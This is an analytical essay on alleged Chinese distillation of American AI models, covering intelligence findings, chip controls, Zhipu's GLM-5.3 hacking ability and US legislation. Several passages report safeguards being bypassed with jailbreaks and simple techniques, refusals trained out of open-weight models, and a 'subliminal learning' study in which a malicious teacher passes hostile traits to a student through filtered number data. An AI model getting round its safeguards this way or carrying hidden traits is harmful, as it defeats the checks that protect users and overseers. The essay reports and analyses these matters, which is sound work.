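Some of the findings describe behaviour that American providers can see for themselves, such as groups of similar accounts, heavy use of new subscriptions and requests for step-by-step reasoning. Some of this evidence evidently came from the companies. The agencies report that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had already reported in February. SecureWorld notes that the agencies also cite industry disclosures about networks with tens of thousands of false accounts. On these points the advisory repeats Anthropic's claims without independently confirming them.

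Other findings go beyond what a provider could normally see. The agencies state that data from Fable went into K3, data from GPT-4o into K2, and answers from various models into Step 4. They also say that software inside the Chinese companies chose routes for requests by price and removed identifying details from them. They may know this from intercepted communications, from informants, or from employees who revealed it in their requests to Claude or ChatGPT. The agencies cite no source for any of this in the company findings. The one footnote in the section on DeepSeek refers to the company's own report on V3.

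The NSA has good reasons to protect its sources, and it may well have seen internal documents that would convince a sceptic. But readers have to take these claims on trust. The dates are among the few details they can check, and the errors there are a reason for some caution about the rest.

The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development, not just a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't establish how much of their models' ability came from it. Fedasiuk had argued a month earlier that distillation explains less of Chinese models' performance than many in Washington would like to believe. He accepted that the companies had committed large-scale fraud, but attributed R1's efficiency mainly to reinforcement learning and credited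 Moonshot with developing its own method for coordinating groups of agents.

The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role. They write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns. The Chinese government could have learned of the practice from the news, since American officials had accused DeepSeek of distillation on television in January 2025. It would matter much more if Chinese officials had known about particular campaigns in advance or helped to run them, but the agencies don't allege that.

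## How much of China's progress rests on American outputs

Anthropic's counts and the agencies' advisory describe what Chinese companies collected from American models, but not how much it improved the Chinese models. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, which appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that distillation in China had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. Researchers collect American models' answers, companies write software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare material for training smaller Chinese models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appealed to developers because they could pay for an expensive American model to solve a hard problem once,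 then reuse the solution to train their own models.

A sample like this can show that the practice exists, how people do it and that they are fairly open about it, but not how much of Chinese AI depends on it. Reuters presumably chose documents that involved distillation, so there is no comparison group of projects that didn't use American models. A paper in which GPT-4o did some translating counts as much as one whose model learned most of its skills from GPT-4o. The sample also misses the conduct at the centre of the dispute, because a company that opens accounts under false names is unlikely to describe this in a patent.

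### Three projects from the review

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the earliest of Reuters's three main examples. The researchers, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, collected solutions to maths problems from OpenAI's o1 models. They picked about 5,000 in which the model reconsidered its own steps, used GPT-4o mini to translate them into Chinese, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples in both languages.

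The purpose was to test whether training on maths would change how the model handled other subjects. Its score on one set of general questions rose from 77.2 to 87.2, but its factual knowledge did not improve. It went from 10.6 to 10.4 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and fell from 69.1 to 62.7 on a Chinese factual test. This fits the finding from the Alpaca period that student models pick up style more easily than facts.

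The team's better-known result came from a separate maths experiment, in which a distilled Qwen model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and o1-preview solved 12. The paper's subtitle therefore includes the phrase "surpassing O1-preview". But *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, points out that the teacher was o1-mini. That model solved 21 of the same problems.

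The paper is also relevant to the accusations against DeepSeek. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so the team prompted the model to expand its published summaries into full reasoning. OpenAI's claim about DeepSeek is technically plausible because a university group could do this two months before DeepSeek released R1. That doesn't show that DeepSeek did the same. Huang and colleagues wrote in a footnote that, because of OpenAI's terms, the distillation was strictly for research and they would not fully disclose it. They also complained that other groups were distilling widely without saying so. If they were right, published papers understate how common distillation is.

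Alibaba's *DistilQwen2.5* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more industrial system, in which models expand a set of instructions, rewrite them, select the most useful examples and check the facts. The team used GPT-4 and GPT-4o for every language except Chinese, for which it preferred Alibaba's own Qwen-max. The starting material included a cleaned-up version of Stanford's Alpaca data, so some of it probably came from text-davinci-003. In a second stage, the student models learned from the probabilities of larger Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares answers.

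| Student | Before | After stage one (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Qwen-max) | After stage two (larger Qwen2.5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 1.5B | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| 3B | 18.0 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| 7B | 31.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |

Over 90% of each gain came in the first stage. How much of that came from OpenAI's models is unclear, because Qwen-max was also used in that stage and a second round of training often adds less than the first. Comparison with a run in which Qwen-max handled all the languages would show what the American models contributed, but the team reports no such run. Larger students also gained proportionally much less. The score doubled for the two smallest models and rose by 11% for the largest, which is still far smaller than Alibaba's flagship models.

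*AgentConductor* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan, used an American model for even less of its training. The project trained a small model to organise a team of AI agents working on a programming problem. For each problem, the model writes a plan listing which agents act at each step and whose work they read. GPT-4o wrote sample plans, including revised plans for cases where the code had failed. The researchers automatically checked the plans' format and complexity, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,500 examples.

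The rest of the training was reinforcement learning. The small model wrote its own plans, the agents carried them out, and the score depended mainly on what happened when the code ran. A plan in the wrong format lost up to 2 points, a program that ran but gave a wrong answer earned 1, and one that passed the tests earned 1.5. So the small model learned what a plan looks like from GPT-4o's samples, then used the test results to learn which plans work. GPT-4o was almost two years old by then, and several Chinese models could probably have written the sample plans just as well.

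### What Beijing encourages

According to Reuters, the Chinese government encourages distillation in its policy documents but does not instruct companies to distil American models. The main example is a policy on AI in manufacturing, in which eight government agencies support model training, fine-tuning and distillation. The agencies drew up the policy on 25 December 2025 and posted it on 7 January 2026, according to CSET's English translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026).

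In this setting, distillation mostly means making models smaller. A factory that wants to inspect welds or plan deliveries needs a cheap, fast model that does one job, and it can distil one from Qwen or DeepSeek as well as from Claude. In the DistilQwen2.5 paper, for example, Alibaba describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to complete database queries almost as well as a 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.4 times as fast.

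Dependence on American models' outputs would conflict with the policy's larger aim. The agencies want China to have a reliable supply of core AI technologies by 2027, as Ma (2026) reports in *China sets 2027 goal for breakthrough in core AI tech*, and MLex's *China targets self-reliant AI technologies by 2027 under manufacturing push* (2026) describes the plan as a push to rely less on foreign technology. A supply isn't reliable if OpenAI can cut it off by closing accounts. Officials may still tolerate training on American outputs in the meantime, but general support for distillation is not evidence that they ordered anyone to copy Claude.

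The same policy could also give Chinese developers an advantage unrelated to American models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that cheap open models let Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics and robots, and that the data from this use may improve later models in ways American companies can't easily match. This forecast is about industrial AI, though, and doesn't explain why Kimi K3 is good at programming.

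### Main reason or one factor

A US official familiar with talks between the two governments in July told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The joint advisory made a similarly strong claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of six companies' development. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

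These positions are hard to compare because the causes interact. A strong base model without good examples of agents at work may be a poor agent, and so may a weak base model with millions of such examples. Taking away either the strong base model or the examples removes most of the ability, so each side can truthfully call its favourite cause essential. A more useful question is how far behind Chinese models would be if their developers had never had American answers and had spent the same time and money on other data. DeepSeek ran a small version of this test, with a Chinese teacher, when it compared a distilled Qwen model with one trained by reinforcement learning. No one has published such an experiment for a flagship model.

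In an October 2026 report, *Minding the Gap*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, tried to compare the accusations with measured progress. Its evidence on distillation comes from Anthropic's February and June reports, so it adds no new counts. For progress, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. The report's online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives the gap between the best American and best Chinese models on several dates. Except for the 2026 scores, the values are approximate readings from a chart.

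| Date | Gap in index points | Distillation alleged by then |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 | None of the campaigns in the advisory |
| January 2025 | about 3 | DeepSeek, from late 2024 |
| November 2025 | about 9 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun |
| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 | All six companies, with Anthropic counting many millions of exchanges |

These dates don't fit the official's claim well. The gap shrank by about 23 points in the 16 months before February 2025, and most of that period came before the earliest campaign the agencies describe. It then tripled in the ten months when the agencies say more and more companies were distilling. It narrowed again by mid-2026, which does fit the claim.

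The index can't show how much of China's progress rests on American outputs, however. The agencies say "at least" late 2024, so there may have been earlier distillation that nobody recorded, and Chinese base models also picked up ChatGPT text from the web. The gap also depends on American progress. DeepSeek released R1 when OpenAI had only recently introduced reasoning models, and the Americans then pulled ahead. SCSP itself warns that "Convergence does not establish causation" and accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

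K3 therefore currently trails by about five points on this index. An unofficial estimate at its release put the lag at six months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a forecast that Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind.

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the sceptical case. It argues that a student can approach its teacher on particular tasks, but nobody can copy a network's architecture or efficiency from its answers. It lists Chinese advances in both areas, including DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. Frontier training also relies increasingly on reinforcement learning.

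The point about architecture is right, and American officials who talk as if Chinese models were simply copies cannot rebut it. But it does more to explain why DeepSeek's models are cheap to train and run than why Chinese models became good agents. A model with an efficient architecture still needs data to learn from. Fudan's other evidence is weaker. The number of models that people have built on Qwen, more than 113,000, measures Qwen's popularity, not where its training data came from. The article also predicts that American restrictions may cause a sudden rise in the cost of late-stage training and a shortage of good synthetic data. That shortage would not occur if distillation mattered as little as the article suggests elsewhere.

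### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Published training methods, such as DeepSeek's for R1, show what is possible without the outputs of American models. But a published method does not list everything used to train a model, as Huang and colleagues' footnote shows.

Tasks on which a student beats its teacher are more informative. If K3 can do something that no Claude or GPT model can, Moonshot must have got at least part of that ability elsewhere. Possible examples include K3's front-end code and its results in computational biology. Alibaba's choice of Qwen-max for Chinese text suggests that its engineers thought no American model was clearly better for that purpose. Small wins are ambiguous, though, because students sometimes outperformed their teachers in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, and a developer can combine the strengths of several teachers.

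The delay between an American release and a comparable Chinese model is weak evidence of copying. Copying would cause a delay, because a model can't learn from another that doesn't exist yet, but a company working alone with fewer chips would also finish later. The length of the delay is better evidence. K3 came within five index points of Fable 5, although Moonshot could have used Fable for at most 19 days before K3's launch, so Fable's answers can hardly explain most of K3's ability. A cleaner test would use an American model that is never released to the public. If Chinese developers match its abilities as quickly as they match those of public models, their access to answers can't matter much.

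The most direct test of this reliance is to cut off access to American models, and something close to that began in the autumn of 2026. Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that, according to someone familiar with Moonshot, safeguards had slowed its work too, and it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. This may overstate the change, since the joint advisory had already listed Google models among those Moonshot distilled.

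This is the best evidence so far that distillation matters to these companies, much stronger than any count of exchanges, because it comes from people close to them and describes an effect on their schedules. But it rests on a few anonymous sources, who may be blaming American safeguards for an ordinary delay. The effect also looks modest. Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, so the safeguards account for some part of a delay of a month or two. Meanwhile, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and credited a new design with making it as good as models three or four times the size. Moonshot lost its preferred teacher models but still had others, so its case doesn't show how it would manage without any.

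### Do chip controls still work?

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that China's rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities from American models. DeepSeek's success had made the American export controls on chips look weak, but Anthropic said that observers who can't see the distillation wrongly take such progress as proof that innovation can get around the controls. It also argued that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so limiting chips limits both ordinary training and distillation. In July it called for tighter controls on these grounds, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

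Others see the same practice as a gap in US policy. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* says, "Distillation sidesteps the logic of US export controls". The controls are meant to keep China from building abilities that need enormous computing power. If a company can buy the results of that computing as text, it needs fewer chips to get the same abilities. Anthropic accepts this part of the argument and says that distillation undermines the controls.

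The disagreement is about whether Chinese labs can use American models' answers in place of chips, or need chips to make use of the answers. Collecting the answers takes almost none of a lab's own chips, because Claude runs on hardware in American companies' data centres. Training on them takes few chips too. DeepSeek used about 180 GPU hours per billion tokens in the first stage of training V3. At that rate, one pass through the 24 billion tokens estimated for DeepSeek's July campaign would take about 4,300 GPU hours, which would cost less than $9,000 at $2 an hour. Several passes, long agent sessions or a bigger model would multiply the hours, but the total would still be small compared with the 2.8 million GPU hours used to train V3.

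Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. Under an American rule in force since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States needs an export licence for its American chips if it offers these companies more computing power than about 750 H100 chips, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. If H100s and H800s are treated as equal, a company with 750 chips would need about five months to repeat V3's training, eight days to repeat R1's and six hours for that single pass through 24 billion tokens.

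So chip limits hardly restrict training on copied answers, but they do restrict training the base model that makes those answers useful, and the long reinforcement learning that usually follows. Anthropic's conclusion that distillation doesn't free a company from needing chips is therefore stronger than its claim about extraction. Cornelißen cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. That supports Anthropic's conclusion, though it also makes K3 look less like a product of distillation.

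If Anthropic is right, having fewer chips should slow Chinese developers even if they can still get American models' outputs, and getting fewer outputs should slow them too. If distillation lets them get around the chip controls, tighter controls should lead mainly to more distillation, and the gap should change little until American companies block distillation. Fudan's article implies a third outcome, in which losing American outputs hurts Chinese companies for a while and then pushes them to innovate faster.

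The insiders' forecasts support Anthropic's view that chips still matter. The insiders expect the new rule to delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. They also expect that if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the time between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would be delayed until about the middle of 2027. Both delays are longer than the one they attribute to the safeguards.

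The effects of the safeguards and the chip rule will be difficult to separate, because the two arrived within months of each other. But Moonshot rents the computing for its training abroad, while Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. If chips are the tighter constraint, Moonshot's Kimi K4 should therefore be delayed more than Z.AI's GLM-5.5. If access to American models' outputs matters more, the delays should be about the same, except for a company that finds another good model whose outputs it can train on.

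## Zhipu and the argument from safety and military use

American officials also object to unauthorised distillation on security grounds. Their main example is Zhipu, the Beijing company that calls itself Z.AI abroad and makes the GLM models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives a full version of the argument, which rests on four premises:

- Distillation gives a student model dangerous abilities, such as hacking, along with useful ones.
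- The teacher's safeguards don't come with them.
- When the developer publishes the student's weights, anyone can download the abilities.
- Chinese companies pass their abilities on to the military.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Zhipu's own comparison of the model with Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 that lacks cybersecurity safeguards and that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

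| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming them | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at spotting weaknesses but was much worse at exploiting them. It also gained less from extra time, completing 25 additional tasks in the last four hours, compared with 66 for Mythos 5.

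Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, an older model it had announced in April. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build a sophisticated exploit (a working attack on a security flaw) from start to finish by itself, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Anthropic's September report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that GLM-5.3 can also build such exploits by itself. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China call the two models' capabilities comparable.

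Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but others have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multistage attacks. It completed three at least once and never completed the other ten, which was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

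### Where the skills came from

In its September threat report, Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude over 17 days in June and July to Zhipu. It says most of the traffic during one ten-day period was used to clean up reasoning text that Zhipu had already extracted, but it counted only 770,609 exchanges passing through the cleaning system, about a quarter of the traffic in those ten days.

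If the 17 days were consecutive, they began no earlier than 15 June, the day before Zhipu released GLM-5.2. The exchanges could therefore have helped train GLM-5.3 but not GLM-5.2. Researchers at the security company Graphistry had already suspected GLM-5.2 of being an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu didn't respond to Axios.

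Anthropic also describes a separate campaign, shortly before GLM-5.3's release, aimed at hacking skills. Zhipu's researchers wrote practice problems, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic doesn't name the other company, but it may have been OpenAI, since the joint advisory lists GPT-5.5 among Zhipu's teacher models. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges this campaign involved or estimate how much GLM-5.3 gained from it.

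Zhipu first tried Claude Fable 5, but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfered. A distiller can't copy answers that the teacher refuses to give. Strong safeguards on a closed model can therefore help prevent both distillation and direct misuse of a dangerous skill, at least until the distiller finds another model with weaker safeguards.

More broadly, Anthropic says its own research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. It has published no figures. The claim is more plausible for hacking, which depends heavily on programming, than for biology, which also requires many facts, because distillation transfers facts less readily than skills.

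Zhipu can point to its own training as an explanation for GLM-5.3's cyber ability. It deliberately added cybersecurity data and practice environments, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu says on the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, that all its gains came from later training, and that its cyber ability grew faster than expected. Reinforcement learning suits hacking, as it does maths, because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded, so Zhipu didn't necessarily need to train on another model's outputs.

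The improvement was large. CAISI measured Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, and Zhipu reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. But the later training is also when a developer would use copied solutions and a borrowed grader, so the base model that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

Two other observations make copying look less important. A security researcher's blog post, *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, describes a private test in which models had to rediscover and exploit flaws that the researchers had found in real systems. GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. Within about five months, Zhipu also matched Mythos Preview's ability to build complete exploits, apparently without access to that model's answers. But Zhipu may have been able to copy GPT-5.5 instead. AISI, the British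 government's AI Security Institute, recorded one of its largest jumps in cyber ability from GPT-5.5, in the same month as the jump from Mythos Preview.

There is public evidence that Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills, though it comes from a competitor. The claim that GLM-5.3 owes its abilities to that attempt is an inference. A Just Security article that calls for sanctions on the distillers concedes that outsiders can hardly measure what a distillation campaign adds.

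### Safeguards that stay behind

Some of Claude's safeguards are classifiers, programs separate from the model that Anthropic runs to detect dangerous requests, and a distiller doesn't copy them. The model's own tendency to refuse such requests could carry over if the training data contained refusals. The models trained on ChatGPT's outputs in 2023 did pick up some of its caution. But a developer collecting solutions to hacking problems will probably discard refusals as failed answers.

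Zhipu added its own safeguards, with mixed results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, though it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The comparison may favor Claude, since Anthropic can train its models against techniques its own staff know, but even a 64% success rate shows that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

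But none of this depends on distillation. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick prompts. Further training can remove a model's refusals whether its developer distilled it from Claude, from a Chinese model or from no model at all. The House committees estimate that doing this to GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. OpenAI's and Meta's open-weight models have the same weakness. Even if Zhipu had copied Claude's refusals perfectly, a criminal could have trained them out, so the premise about safeguards is true but concerns open release more than distillation.

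A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This protection should last longer than a refusal, because removing refusals doesn't restore a skill the model never learned. But the model's predecessor had scored 33%, so leaving out the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

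Either the filter missed a lot of relevant material or most of the skill came from general programming and reasoning. The second explanation would support Anthropic's claim that a student model can get better at hacking from exchanges that aren't about hacking. It would also mean that a developer can't remove much of the danger without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

### What a student can inherit unnoticed

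A distiller may fail to copy a model's safeguards. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) investigated the opposite problem of whether a student model can pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data.

The researchers told a version of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A program discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

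Another version used a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure computer code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with none before.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and training has moved the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs change when the parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. With a squared-error loss, one small training step of size $\eta$ on the teacher's outputs moves the student by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, so

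$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The product can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. Learning to reproduce the numbers also moves it towards the parameters that produce the preference for owls. The argument fails if the two models start with different parameters, because the teacher's change then doesn't correspond to any particular direction in the student.

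Claude and GLM presumably have different base models, so GLM should learn what Claude's answers contain but not Claude's hidden traits. Subliminal learning therefore isn't a reliable way to pass Anthropic's safety training to a Chinese student model, and it probably doesn't pass on Claude's hidden faults either. The risk is greater between models from the same company. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so if Zhipu trained one on the other's outputs, a fault could pass between them through data that looks harmless.

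### What open release changes

Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights under the MIT License and, according to Axios, conceded that it can't control what people do with them. This makes the premise about open release the best supported of the four.

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. This doesn't show that the attacker needed open weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models, and it isn't evidence about distillation.

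Criminals and spies use closed models too. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking group that used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic could ban the group's accounts.

Open weights also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this, and Graphistry recommended GLM-5.2 for trials in cybersecurity work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that early tests of other open models suggest the threat may be smaller than feared. But defenders also benefit from getting capable models before attackers do. In the months when only selected organisations had Mythos Preview, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. If distillation shortens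 that lag, defenders have less time to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools, though no one has shown how much it shortens it.

### Zhipu and the Chinese military

China has a policy called military-civil fusion, which, according to CSET, encourages the armed forces and state-owned defence groups to work more closely with the civilian sector. The policy makes it plausible that a skill developed at a private company will reach the military, but it doesn't show that any particular skill has.

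The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI. The department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company acts against American security interests, so the listing is weaker than a court finding. It came 17 months before the Zhipu traffic that Anthropic counted, so that traffic can't have been the reason.

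Procurement records are more concrete. In October 2024 the Chinese military sought to run GLM models on an office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises the House committees' findings. A notice dated 10 July 2026 was for a DeepSeek model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" at a cyber training facility. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also found that defence companies had won military contracts to develop AI tools. These documents show interest and spending, but the committees identified no live operation in which the military used DeepSeek.

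The committees also report that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August, the month Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed, which may have been hacking, office software or something else. The classified annex to the committees' report may contain more detail.

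Open release makes such a channel less important. A military unit, like anyone else, can download GLM-5.3 or an American open-weight model. It would need Zhipu's cooperation only for special training, technical support or models the company hasn't released.

No public evidence shows a skill passing from an American model through a distilled Chinese one into a military system. In the closest documented case, a user of Moonshot's Kimi submitted surveillance-camera data from Chengdu and asked whether the person being tracked was behaving abnormally. Anthropic believes the user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The request was among those that Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude, so no student model was involved.

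## Washington's measures and Beijing's reply

American officials have called unauthorised distillation a threat to national security, but the measures they have announced are mostly instructions to their own agencies. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models.

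Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital, so the memorandum doesn't treat the technique itself as an offence. According to Asia Times, he also wrote that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can do about as well on selected benchmarks and cost less. This is compatible with the intelligence agencies' stronger-sounding claim in September that distillation was the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' development, because a model can depend heavily on the original and still perform worse.

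Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises the memorandum's four commitments. The government would tell American AI companies who is distilling their models and how, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Only the last could hurt a distiller, and it doesn't commit the government to any particular penalty.

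Defense One (2026) noted that the memorandum names no company. The memorandum accuses entities based mainly in China, not the Chinese government, but some coverage missed this distinction. The Washington Examiner, for example, used the headline *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that followed in June, is also an instruction to the executive branch. None of these documents imposes any obligation on Chinese companies.

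### What H.R. 8283 would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would give the government deadlines and a list of penalties to consider. Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

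| Step | Deadline after the bill becomes law | Does the government have to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Determine which foreign organisations have distilled closed American models without authorisation, and who sold them access | 180 days | Yes |
| Report to Congress, with annual updates for three years | 210 days | Yes |
| Publish advice on detecting and preventing it | 210 days | Yes |
| Publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | None | Yes |
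| Vote on adding distillers and their resellers to the Entity List | 210 days | It must vote, but can vote no |
| Freeze their property in the United States | None | No, the President "may" |

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. Freezing a company's property is much harsher, because it would prohibit Americans from dealing in anything the company owns that is in the United States or held by an American.

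The government doesn't need the bill to put companies on the Entity List or freeze their property. The Commerce Department already decides who goes on the list, and the President can already freeze foreign property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act after declaring a national emergency. Just Security urges officials to consider these powers without waiting for Congress. The bill would mainly add a public record. The government normally builds sanctions cases on secret evidence, and the public debate about distillation has relied heavily on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose.

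Just Security expects the assessment to establish how much distillation contributes to each Chinese developer's models. That would be very useful, but the bill doesn't clearly require it. The assessment would have to cover which organisations carried out distillation, from which countries, by what methods and with what economic and security consequences, and whether Chinese government agencies gave material help. On the government's role, the joint advisory in September said only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns.

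The Entity List vote applies only to organisations that distil American models, or help others to do so, after the government has completed its first assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, officials would have 30 days to detect a new campaign, trace it to a company and vote. The bill wouldn't require a vote over the campaigns that prompted it, although the President could still freeze the property of the companies behind them.

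The public list also covers only distillation in the past year. If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and the assessment finished on its deadline in late June 2027, the campaign that Anthropic says DeepSeek ran in July 2026 would count, but anything DeepSeek did to train R1 would be more than a year too old.

### Where the bills stand

Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so members often try to attach other bills to it. Huizenga did this in June with the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which contains nearly all of H.R. 8283. The main change was to put the Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, in charge of the assessment and the public list. Commerce already runs the Entity List, so this would put most of the work in one department. The amendment kept the limit on the Entity List vote.

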